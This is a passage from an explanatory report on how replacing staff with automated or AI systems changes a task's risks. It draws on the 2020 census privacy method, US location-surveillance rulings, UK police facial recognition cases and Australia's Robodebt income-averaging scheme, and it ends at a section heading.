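# When Replacing People with an AI System Changes the Task

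## The assumption that a replacement leaves the task unchanged

Public agencies and companies increasingly use software for work that their staff used to do, such as checking benefit claims, screening job applications or searching police photographs for a face. They often make the like-for-like assumption, which is the belief that moving a task from people to a system leaves its purpose and risks unchanged. A task here means the work as staff do it in practice, including steps that no written description mentions.

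The assumption is that replacing people with an AI system changes neither the task's purpose nor its risk profile. The purpose is the aim that a law or policy sets for the task. The risk profile covers which harms the task can cause, how often, to whom, how severely, and how readily people notice and undo them. An organisation can be wrong about the risks even if it is right that the purpose stays the same.

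Suppose a town issues parking permits only to residents. A clerk checks each renewal against the electoral roll. When a name is missing, the clerk phones the applicant, who usually turns out to be a foreign national or to have just moved in. The town then buys a program that makes the same check and refuses every renewal without a match. The permit rules and their purpose have not changed, but the program refuses genuine residents whom the clerk would have approved, most of them foreign nationals and new arrivals. Some of them find out only when they get a parking fine.

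### Why the assumption is attractive

If a new system does the same task as before, the approvals for the old task seem to cover it. The agency then needs no new law, no budget debate and no new legal, safety or impact assessment. Australian officials gave their Cabinet an assurance of this sort about Robodebt, an automated scheme for raising welfare debts. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, exempts some systems that do only minor tasks from its rules for high-risk systems.

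Engineering habits encourage the same assumption. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer science students learn in their first course to describe a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. A clerk and a program that give the same answers to the same files are interchangeable under this description, which leaves out the clerk's phone call.

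The assumption is sometimes true. A spreadsheet that adds up a column of figures does much the same job as the bookkeeper who added it by hand, and an agency that reviewed every such change would have little time for other work. Three schools of thought still dispute the assumption as a starting point.

### The handoff model and the 2020 census

Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum, who study technology and values, use the word handoff for the transfer of a function from one kind of actor or component to another. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, they argue that swapping functionally interchangeable parts can still change the ethics and politics of a system, because people, machines and software work in different ways and connect differently to their surroundings. These differences affect the values the system serves. Mulligan's earlier *Handoffs with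 Integrity* (2016) listed privacy, autonomy, fairness and responsibility as the values at risk.

Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, set out the five things that an analyst examines:

- the functions of the system and of its parts;
- the components, whether human or technical;
- the points at which the components connect;
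- the mode in which one component acts on another;
- the trigger, or the reason for the change.

Whether a replacement seems to change the task depends largely on how "function" is defined. Mulligan and Nissenbaum include both a system's goals and how it works, "as a designer or engineer might explain it". Someone who defines function by goals alone will often conclude that nothing has changed. Unlocking a phone by fingerprint serves the same goal as unlocking it by passcode, yet the change shifts the roles of developers and users and brings different threats to privacy. *Through the Handoff Lens* (Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes the same point about driverless cars, driver-assistance systems and connected cars, which all carry a person from one place to another but have different consequences for the passenger's privacy, autonomy and responsibility.

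Abdu and colleagues applied the model to the US Census Bureau, which must by law keep census answers confidential. For earlier censuses, its statisticians swapped some records and suppressed others before publication. For 2020, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to the data. A number called epsilon limits how far any one person's answers can shift the odds of a given published result. A smaller epsilon gives stronger privacy but less accurate counts. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the algorithm takes the final census records, makes noisy versions of key counts, and adjusts these into a new file with one record for each person and housing unit. The adjustment removes impossible results, such as an area with a negative population.

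The Bureau presented the method as a more powerful way to do what it had always done. Abdu and colleagues accept that the function was ostensibly the same, but found that much else had changed. The meaning of confidentiality widened to include protection against outsiders who try to reconstruct individual records and a mathematical guarantee against future attacks, which gave the Bureau plausible deniability if harm came later. Influence shifted from statisticians to computer scientists, and many demographers and advocates who knew the old system could not follow the new one with confidence. A few abstract judgements, such as how large to set epsilon, replaced numerous judgements about which records to swap or suppress.

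The counts changed too. In 2010 the Bureau published the total population of each of more than 11 million census blocks exactly as counted. In 2020 it altered the population figures for every area smaller than a state. The National Congress of American Indians asked it to leave the state-level figures for tribal areas exact, and the Bureau refused. These figures help determine political representation and public funding. Abowd and colleagues write that the Bureau chose which statistics to exempt from the noise "as matter of policy".

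The Bureau consulted widely on the details of differential privacy, but outsiders had no say in whether to adopt it because of how the Bureau interpreted its legal duty. A public body that sees a new method as another way to meet an existing duty can choose that method without outside input.

Some of the changes were improvements. The old method protected people only while its details stayed secret, whereas the Bureau could publish the code of the new one. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) reports that the Bureau had released neither the details of its earlier techniques nor their effect on accuracy, so outside users could not check whether the new errors were larger than the old. The case involves no AI, and Abdu and colleagues worked from public documents and did not measure harm to anyone. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that new decisions about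 whose figures stay exact, and who gets to argue about them, can go unnoticed when the legal purpose stays the same.

### The substitution myth

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In 1951 a report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Designers have used such lists ever since to divide work between the two. The lists are nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

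Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that lists of what people and machines each do better are inadequate for deciding what to automate. Such lists treat automation as a quantitative matter of who does what, but its real effects are qualitative because people change their practice, skills and routines around the machine. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that automation can directly replace human tasks without fundamentally changing how the whole system behaves. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) describes the myth in these terms and applies it to AI tools for designers.

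A computer help desk illustrates the critics' point. *Impacts of machine learning on work* imagines a system that answers users' support questions. Someone must still notice the problem, collect the information the system needs, explain the diagnosis to the user and carry out the repair, and all of this work has to adapt to the system. AI systems also create new work, for which *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025) relays three names: "compensating patchwork" when people fill in for a system that breaks down, "peripheral patchwork" when they watch over a supposedly autonomous machine, and "collaborative patchwork" when they help it cope with changes such as the weather. An organisation that compares only the worker with the software replacing them will miss this work and the risks of doing it badly.

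The word "myth" can mislead, since software does replace labour. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which tested software on governance-review tasks in a synthetic environment, argues that if a system does work that people used to do, with fewer human hours and at unchanged output and quality, it has substituted for part of their work, even if the remaining staff are now called supervisors. That is correct, and it is compatible with Dekker and Woods's argument. But the like-for-like assumption takes unchanged output and quality for granted, when they should be tested.

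Some human factors researchers object on more practical grounds that engineers must decide what to automate, and that Dekker and Woods's preferred question, how to make people and machines "get along together", gives them little guidance. This is somewhat persuasive as a criticism of Dekker and Woods's advice to designers, but it doesn't refute their observation that introducing a new machine changes the work around it.

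### The ripple effect trap

Selbst and colleagues warned computer scientists who try to build fair machine-learning systems about five "traps" that follow from ignoring the social setting. One of these, the ripple effect trap, is the failure to see how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters.

The main example is the risk score in criminal courts. Without scores, a probation officer draws on personal observation to recommend whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge makes up her own mind. With scores, the judge sees a calculated number before she decides. She may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion into her work, and her response may change as she gets used to it. The score can also change what the court cares about. At sentencing, it estimates how dangerous an offender is, which bears on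 preventing further crimes, only one of at least seven recognised reasons for punishment. Rehabilitation has no comparable number, so judges may come to give it less weight.

Selbst and colleagues draw on older research about organisations for support. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians, who were already in conflict, began to struggle over who could run the machines and interpret the images. People also adjust their behaviour to whatever an institution measures, as they do with credit scores. A defendant filling in a risk questionnaire may guess that having friends with arrest records looks bad, and lie. The answers then no longer resemble the ones the developers built the tool for.

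The direction of these ripple effects is still unpredictable, since a judge may rely on a score or ignore it. Selbst and colleagues therefore propose a test that a replacement could pass. They say developers should ask whether the technology affects its setting predictably enough that the problem it solves "remains unchanged after its introduction", and should run pilot studies to find out.

All three bodies of thought rest mainly on case studies and conceptual argument. They give strong reason to expect that a replacement will change something, but much weaker reason to think the change will be harmful or large. To find out whether it is for a particular system, an agency has to count the system's mistakes.

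### Counting mistakes

Imagine an agency that uses a system to look for overpayments among 10,000 benefit recipients, with these invented results:

| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of people examined who have the trait, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 160 of 650, or about 25%. A system that flags only 5% of the people without the trait can still be wrong about three-quarters of the people it flags, because people without the trait far outnumber those with it.

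If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *h* the share of overpaid people whom the system catches (here 80%), then precision equals *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Precision therefore depends on whom the agency examines as well as on the quality of the system.

This kind of counting assumes that someone can tell who was really overpaid. Often an organisation wants to know something harder to observe, so a model's developers train it to predict a measurable outcome instead, called the target variable. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* treats the choice of target variable as a measurement problem, in which assumptions about an abstract quality need testing. A model can predict its target variable accurately and still be a poor guide to the decision. For example, a court tool may predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, while the judge has to decide between release,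 bail and detention.

### Rules, predictions and language models

How a system goes wrong depends partly on what kind of system it is. Fixed-rule automation applies instructions that people wrote in advance, like the parking program that refuses any name missing from the roll. A machine-learned predictor uses patterns in past cases to assign a score or category to a new one. A language model generates text in response to text. An agent, usually built on a language model, also takes actions such as searching records or sending messages. The inputs and outputs of generative AI are open-ended (*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, 2025), so one model can take over many different tasks or help people with them.

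The choice between fixed-rule software and AI agents matters even when the written task is identical. *The Last Human Gate* compared the two on the same kind of review work and found measurable differences in evidence handling, reliability and cost.

The claim about purpose can also fail with language models. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) examined proposals to replace human participants in research and technology development with language models. A model can give fluent answers to a researcher's questions. But people take part partly to have their interests represented and to gain some influence over the result, and researchers learn from interacting with them. The paper concludes that substitution undermines all three.

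Several of the best-documented cases of replacement, including Robodebt, used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Their lessons about scale, missing checks and borrowed approvals also apply to AI, because these problems come from taking people out of a process, whatever software replaces them. Their lessons about the errors themselves apply less well. A bad rule makes the same mistake in every case that fits it, and a lawyer can find the fault by reading the rule. A trained model may contain no readable rule, and a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

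A replacement can alter a task in five main ways. When each check costs almost nothing, an organisation can examine everyone instead of a few people. Informal safeguards, like the clerk's phone call, can disappear along with the staff who provided them. A system may answer a different question from the one that staff answered, or draw new inferences about people. Errors may fall on different people, and a shared model or rule can repeat one mistake across many cases. The remaining staff may switch from doing the work to checking the system's output, which requires different skills.

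## What changes when a task becomes cheap to repeat

Most tasks have an unwritten limit because they take time that somebody has to pay for. A police force that must put officers in cars to follow a suspect will follow few people, and will stop when the case no longer seems worth the money. A benefits office with ten investigators opens only as many files as they can read. When a system makes each repetition nearly free, this limit disappears, even if the rules, the purpose and the accuracy of each check stay the same. Robodebt's volume grew in this way.

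Physical and technological barriers make some conduct so costly that people are protected from it as if they had a legal right, although no law grants one. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls these protections structural privacy rights, as Bankston and Soltani (2014) explain in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. New technology can remove the barrier without anyone deciding to remove the protection, so Surden advises lawmakers to replace lost practical barriers with legal ones.

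A protection that nobody designed arguably deserves little respect. High costs shield the guilty as well as the innocent, and officers who can watch only a few people may choose them unfairly. In some tasks, losing the limit is an improvement. A pharmacy that can check every prescription for dangerous drug combinations, instead of only a sample, has little reason to go back. The loss matters more when the check itself intrudes on people, or when a mistake leads to an accusation. Both are true of police surveillance, and American judges have argued for more than a decade about what should happen when it becomes cheap.

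### The price of following a car

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Under the usual test, police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the car's movements, since anyone can see the car.

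*United States v. Jones* (2012) tested that rule. Government agents had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the device, but five justices wrote or joined opinions saying that such long tracking invades a reasonable expectation of privacy. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and few investigations could have justified the expense.

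Bankston and Soltani supplied the figures that Alito did not, using an hourly cost of $50 per FBI agent. Following a driver through a city without being noticed takes about five cars, one for each direction the driver might turn and another to move ahead of the team. A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car cuts this to one car with two agents, who follow the signal. Two agents need an hour to fit a GPS device and an hour to remove it, and the service fee is about $40 a month. A phone company can supply a customer's location with no agents in the field.

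| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location, cheapest carrier | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over four weeks, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device. The beeper saves far less, because agents still have to drive behind the suspect. The table also shows that each extra hour of pursuit costs another $275, which gives a supervisor a reason to call it off. The GPS device costs $240 whether it stays on the suspect's car for a day or a month, so once agents have fitted it, they save nothing by stopping early.

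Bankston and Soltani propose that using a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They concede that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the Supreme Court's decisions, which permitted beeper tracking on public roads and treated GPS tracking as a search. Because they compare each technique only with the previous generation of technology, five successive threefold price cuts would never trigger the rule, although together they would make surveillance 243 times cheaper. Their figures also leave out equipment purchases and the work of reading the data, and that work may be the largest remaining expense once collection is almost free.

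A more basic objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome efficiency, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. Judge Richard Posner had recognised the difficulty in another GPS tracking case in 2007. A programme that tracked every vehicle in the country could be described as "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers" to follow them, but he thought it premature to rule that such a programme could raise no constitutional question. The description is accurate in a sense, but the like-for-like assumption behind it is especially implausible here, because no government would ever have hired ten million more officers.

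### From one suspect to everyone nearby

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police suspected a man of a string of shop robberies and ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which of its cell sites his phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held that this was a search. It pointed out that phone companies keep such records about everyone, so once the police have a suspect, they can look up where that person has been without having decided in advance whom to follow.

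Eight years later, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered a case that began without a suspect. In May 2019 a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He appeared to be talking on a phone, according to witnesses and camera footage, but the police could learn nothing more. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were inside a chosen area at a chosen time. The area was a circle with a radius of 150 metres that also included a church.

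The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service logged the positions of its users' phones about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous records for 19 users who had been inside the circle in the hour around the robbery. Officers chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. They then chose three and received their names. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery.

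Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the police had conducted a search, even though they obtained only two hours of data and got it from a company. The vote was 6–3, with four justices joining Kagan's opinion and Neil Gorsuch agreeing with the result for different reasons. The ruling does not forbid geofence warrants, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether this one was valid.

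Kagan's reasoning depends heavily on how little work such a search takes. With Location History, officers could reconstruct people's comings and goings in any area "with no real effort". Google had in effect already been watching any place that later interested them, whether a crime scene, a protest march or a private home. Police in earlier times usually could not record every movement of one car, let alone carry out "tireless and absolute surveillance" of any number of people in any number of places.

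Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. Some of this growth must reflect police forces learning that the method existed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of cost. They do show how quickly a method can spread when using it requires a form but no extra officers. Geofence warrants spread despite some uncertainty, noted by Kagan, about how often they work.

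According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, the police first asked for the wider data and the account details of all 19 users. They cut the list because Google insisted, not because the warrant required it. Even the shorter list exposed journeys to and from homes, a school and a hospital. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants, so a design decision restored a practical barrier that an earlier design had removed.

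These cases concern tracking devices and databases, not AI, but the argument about cost applies to any technology that makes a task cheaper to repeat. The cases provide no evidence of how often an AI system makes mistakes or how those mistakes affect people.

### Would it matter if an officer had followed him?

Gorsuch agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's property, because he regards the location records as Chatrie's own. But he found the majority's argument about privacy unconvincing. An officer may follow a man through public streets for an hour or two without conducting a search, and Gorsuch asked why following him electronically for as long should be any different.

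An officer who tailed Chatrie for two hours might have learned more than the location data showed, since he would have seen whom Chatrie met. That is a good objection to any claim that two hours of location data are especially revealing, but tailing one man is not what the technology replaced. No officer could have tailed Chatrie before the robbery, because nobody suspected him until police found him through the records. To get the same result by older means, the police would have had to follow everyone who came near the credit union, or any other place where a crime might happen, before any crime had occurred.

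Kagan made a similar point in her opinion when she refused to let constitutional protection depend on the quantity of data. The government had argued that a few hours of data should be exempt from constitutional limits. Kagan replied that short records can still expose private matters, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer, and that officers can aim a search at those places. She added that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only to large intrusions. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. And when officials can pick any two hours from a complete record, the shortness of the extract is "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". An exemption would also be hard to administer, because if six hours were exempt, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for six hours in the morning and another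 six after lunch.

Alito, who had written forcefully about practical protections in *Jones*, dissented. He still saw a difference between four weeks of tracking and two hours. In his view, the majority's reasoning depended entirely on whether a method lets the police obtain location information easily, with technology that did not exist in "an earlier age". He asked how that reasoning would apply to shopping histories, web searches and payment records, which can be just as revealing and which the police also could not easily collect in the past.

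Kagan has the better answer to the claim that nothing changed. Alito's question remains hard because almost every modern database is easy to access, and a rule that treated them all alike would do little to identify which ones deserve protection. When a task takes less money or effort to repeat, there is good reason to reexamine it, but that change alone doesn't settle what to conclude.

### Looking for faces in a crowd

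An officer who has studied photographs of wanted people can look for them in a busy street, but can remember only so many faces, gets tired, and pays attention to only a small part of the crowd. Live facial recognition takes over the search. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes it as "a real-time aid to help officers" locate people on a watchlist, which makes it sound like the same job with better equipment.

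In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the judges Holgate and Farbey explain how police facial recognition works. Cameras capture the faces of people in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for each person on a watchlist and scores how alike they are. If the score reaches a level the police set in advance, the system alerts officers, who compare the two images and decide what to do. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the person's data and blurs the face on the officers' screens.

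Officers still decide whom to stop, but the police now examine many more people before that decision. The software measures the face of everyone who passes, several per second, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police. The automatic deletion is an important difference from *Chatrie*, because it prevents officers from going back later to find out who walked past. That protection now depends on a setting and a policy, where before it came from officers' poor memory for strangers.

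From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police tested cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The police also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. Comparing one area with its own past cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. The arrests are still a real benefit, and officers working from memory would probably have missed many of these people.

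When each scan takes little effort, it also becomes practical to look for more kinds of people. The Home Office reports that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had broken their conditions. Monitoring such offenders is a legitimate police duty, but it differs from finding a suspect on the run because most of the people stopped, though correctly identified, had apparently done nothing that called for arrest.

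The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of facial recognition vans available to police forces in England and Wales. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) cites local press reports that the Metropolitan Police will install permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026.

### Why examining everyone produces more false alerts

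Checking everyone instead of selected people affects accuracy as well as privacy, because precision, the share of alerts that are correct, falls as the base rate falls. For example, a system might detect 90% of wanted people and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else.

Suppose the police use it only where they have strong grounds for suspicion, so that one in ten of the people they examine is wanted. Precision is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0009), or about 99%. Now suppose they point it at a shopping street where one person in 10,000 is wanted. Precision becomes 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0009999), or about 8%. The same calculation for a million people in each setting looks like this:

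| | One in ten is wanted | One in 10,000 is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people | 100,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 90,000 | 90 |
| People not wanted | 900,000 | 999,900 |
| False alerts | 900 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |

The software is the same in both columns, and a laboratory test of its accuracy would give the same results. The number of false alerts is also nearly the same, but the second setting has far fewer correct alerts because there are so few wanted people to find. An officer who learned to trust alerts in the first setting and still trusted them in the second would be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

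High cost tends to keep the base rate of guilt high among the people being checked. A police force that pays $275 an hour to follow someone needs a reason to choose that person, and the reason makes that person more likely to be guilty. When checking costs almost nothing, the force no longer needs a reason, and the base rate falls towards that of the general public. An agency that approved a system because it worked well on a few well-chosen suspects therefore has no evidence about its precision in a crowd.

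The remedy is a much lower false positive rate. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a million instead of one in a thousand, and still detected 90% of wanted people, precision on the shopping street would return to about 99%. The police can lower the rate by requiring a higher similarity score for an alert, but they will then miss more of the people they want. The 0.1% rate in the example is illustrative, and the rate in real deployments may be far lower. At 0.1%, the Croydon cameras would have produced about 470 false alerts alongside the 173 arrests.

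Working out a face-matching system's real precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, requires the number of alerts and the number that were wrong, not just the numbers of arrests and passers-by. It helps to have both alert figures for different groups of people, since face-matching errors affect some groups more than others. For most people, a false alert means a few minutes' delay and some embarrassment, but some false alerts have led to wrongful arrest.

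### What the English courts decided

The leading English case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued after coming within range of the force's facial recognition cameras on two occasions. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds:

- The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires.
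- The force's data protection impact assessment, a legally required study of the risks to people whose data it handled, did not assess those risks properly.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and so had breached its duty to consider equality.

All three failures came from assuming that existing rules and checks were good enough for a new way of working. An officer scanning a crowd from memory doesn't need written criteria for a watchlist of hundreds, and nobody tests the officer for racial bias in recognising faces before a shift.

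Bridges also argued that the use of the cameras was disproportionate, given how many people they scanned, but he lost on this point. The court said that the effect on him was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it too. This reasoning makes sense for deciding one person's claim, but it is a poor guide for an agency choosing a system, since a thousand brief, mistaken stops are worse than one. It is also hard to reconcile with the American justices' concern about surveillance that covers everyone, where the intrusion on any single person may be just as small.

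The Metropolitan Police also faced a legal challenge in 2026. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was stopped near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him with a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy still let officers use the cameras almost anywhere. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy, which the force rewrote in September 2024, allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. It also sets out who may go on a watchlist and requires officers to weigh the effect on people's rights before each use. The judges found that the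 policy met the standard the South Wales policy had failed.

The judgment considered whether the rules on police facial recognition were clear enough. Clear rules can still permit a great deal of scanning, so the judgment should not be read as approval of the technology at every scale. Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police have the power to use it, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They offered a mathematical analysis, by a professor of operational research, of how much of London the policy left open to the cameras. The judges refused to admit it because the reach of the technology did not help them decide whether the rules were clear. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

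Parliament may now set its own limit. On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law on police facial recognition, a code of practice and an independent watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes these as high-level proposals, and EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) names the Police Reform Bill as the way to enact them.

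The planned law would allow the police to use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. This is close to Surden's recommendation to replace a practical limit with a legal one. How much the law restricts the police will depend on the length of the watchlist. Officers looking for one person would need some reason to think that person is nearby, but with thousands of names on the list, they could believe on almost any afternoon that someone on it might be on Oxford Street.

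## Checks that staff performed and the system does not

Written procedures describe only part of what staff do. When workers in a dispute follow the rulebook exactly, a tactic known as work-to-rule, the work usually slows badly. On ordinary days they telephone people, notice odd details and make sensible exceptions without being told to. A developer who builds a system from the rulebook leaves all of this out.

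Such work is easy to overlook. When the parking clerk phones an applicant and then approves the renewal, the file shows only the approval. Her employer can measure the time she spends on the phone but has no record of the wrong refusals her calls prevented. Informal work can also be harmful, since an official who makes exceptions may make them for friends. An agency therefore needs to know what its staff actually do before it can tell whether it will lose anything by replacing them.

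Agencies also drop checks that are part of the official procedure, because those checks take time. Australia's Robodebt scheme lost checks of both kinds.

### How officials found overpayments before Robodebt

Australian law sets most working-age benefits by what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which then ran welfare payments. Employers separately reported what they paid each worker to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year. For decades the department compared the two sets of records to find people who seemed to have earned more than they declared.

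*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview of the 2023 report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The overview explains that a mismatch used to be only a reason to look further. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether the difference had a simple explanation. If it did not, the officer used legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. The department raised a debt, if at all, only after these checks.

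Officers sometimes divided a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the practice back more than 30 years. Officers used it when a full investigation had failed to establish what someone earned in each fortnight, and the recipient often agreed that the average was about right. Apparently, few of these cases led to an overestimate, and even fewer led to a complaint.

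### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 notices a week

In 2014 the department had far more mismatches than its officers could check. It had matched 260,000 people for the 2013–14 financial year and expected to review about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases. It had never reviewed another 866,857 matches from the previous three years. One official, Jason Ryman, asked in an email "why do we need to seek additional verification" before using data from a trusted source such as the tax office.

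The resulting scheme differed from the old reviews in five ways, according to the Royal Commission:

- The tax office's figure became the main evidence of income. The department could raise a debt from it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.
- Recipients had to disprove the figure, whereas officers had previously gathered the evidence.
- Averaging became automatic whenever a recipient did not supply other information that the department accepted.
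- The whole process was meant to run online, with as little work by staff as possible.
- The department pursued debts from several past years together, going back about five years, where it had previously reviewed one year at a time.

The department ran a pilot and a manual version in 2015. It tried the online system on about 1,000 people from July 2016, and in September began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of people its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online, and managers told officers to send callers back to the website.

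### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13, and claims a benefit only for those 13. She reports her income correctly throughout. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000 during the year.

The system divides $26,000 by 26, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. It therefore treats her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she was out of work and reported no earnings to the department.

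The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and that recipients lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above $150:

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | $600 |
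| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $175 |

On the averaged figures, the department has overpaid her by $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 over 13 fortnights. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $6,077.50. She actually owes nothing. Averaging understates her earnings in the first half of the year by as much as it overstates them in the second, but the two errors do not cancel because she claimed no benefit while she was working.

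If the employer had reported the dates she worked, the system could have averaged her pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers were allowed to give only the financial year. An officer could have solved the problem by asking her when she left her job.

This was close to what happened to Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that such debts were unlawful. Amato had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and claimed a student benefit for the second half. The system spread her wages over all twelve months.

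Her earnings pattern was common. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and described the results in a 2023 article republished by Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income throughout the year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. Most people's fortnightly income sometimes differed from their average by more than $200.

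The department had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found an internal analysis from late 2014 in which averaging increased debts by about 13%. In another analysis, averaging showed an overpayment in 94% of cases from 2010–11. Some of these debts may have been real, since the records had already failed to match. But a method that finds a debt in almost every file is of little use for identifying who owes money.

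### Why the added files were less likely to contain real debts

The department expected large savings from its backlog because it assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexplained discrepancies included a lot of unpaid debt. The Royal Commission questioned this assumption because a discrepancy does not necessarily mean that anyone was overpaid, and because officers had already picked out the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money owed.

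Experienced staff, or their risk rules, had ranked most of the remaining files lower. Smaller discrepancies are more likely to have innocent explanations, such as a job that lasted only part of the year. Real debts were therefore probably less common in the backlog than in the files officers chose, which alone would have reduced precision.

The checking also got worse. Robodebt replaced careful investigation of the most promising files with a rule that could create a debt where none existed, and it applied that rule to less promising files.

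### Who has to prove the debt

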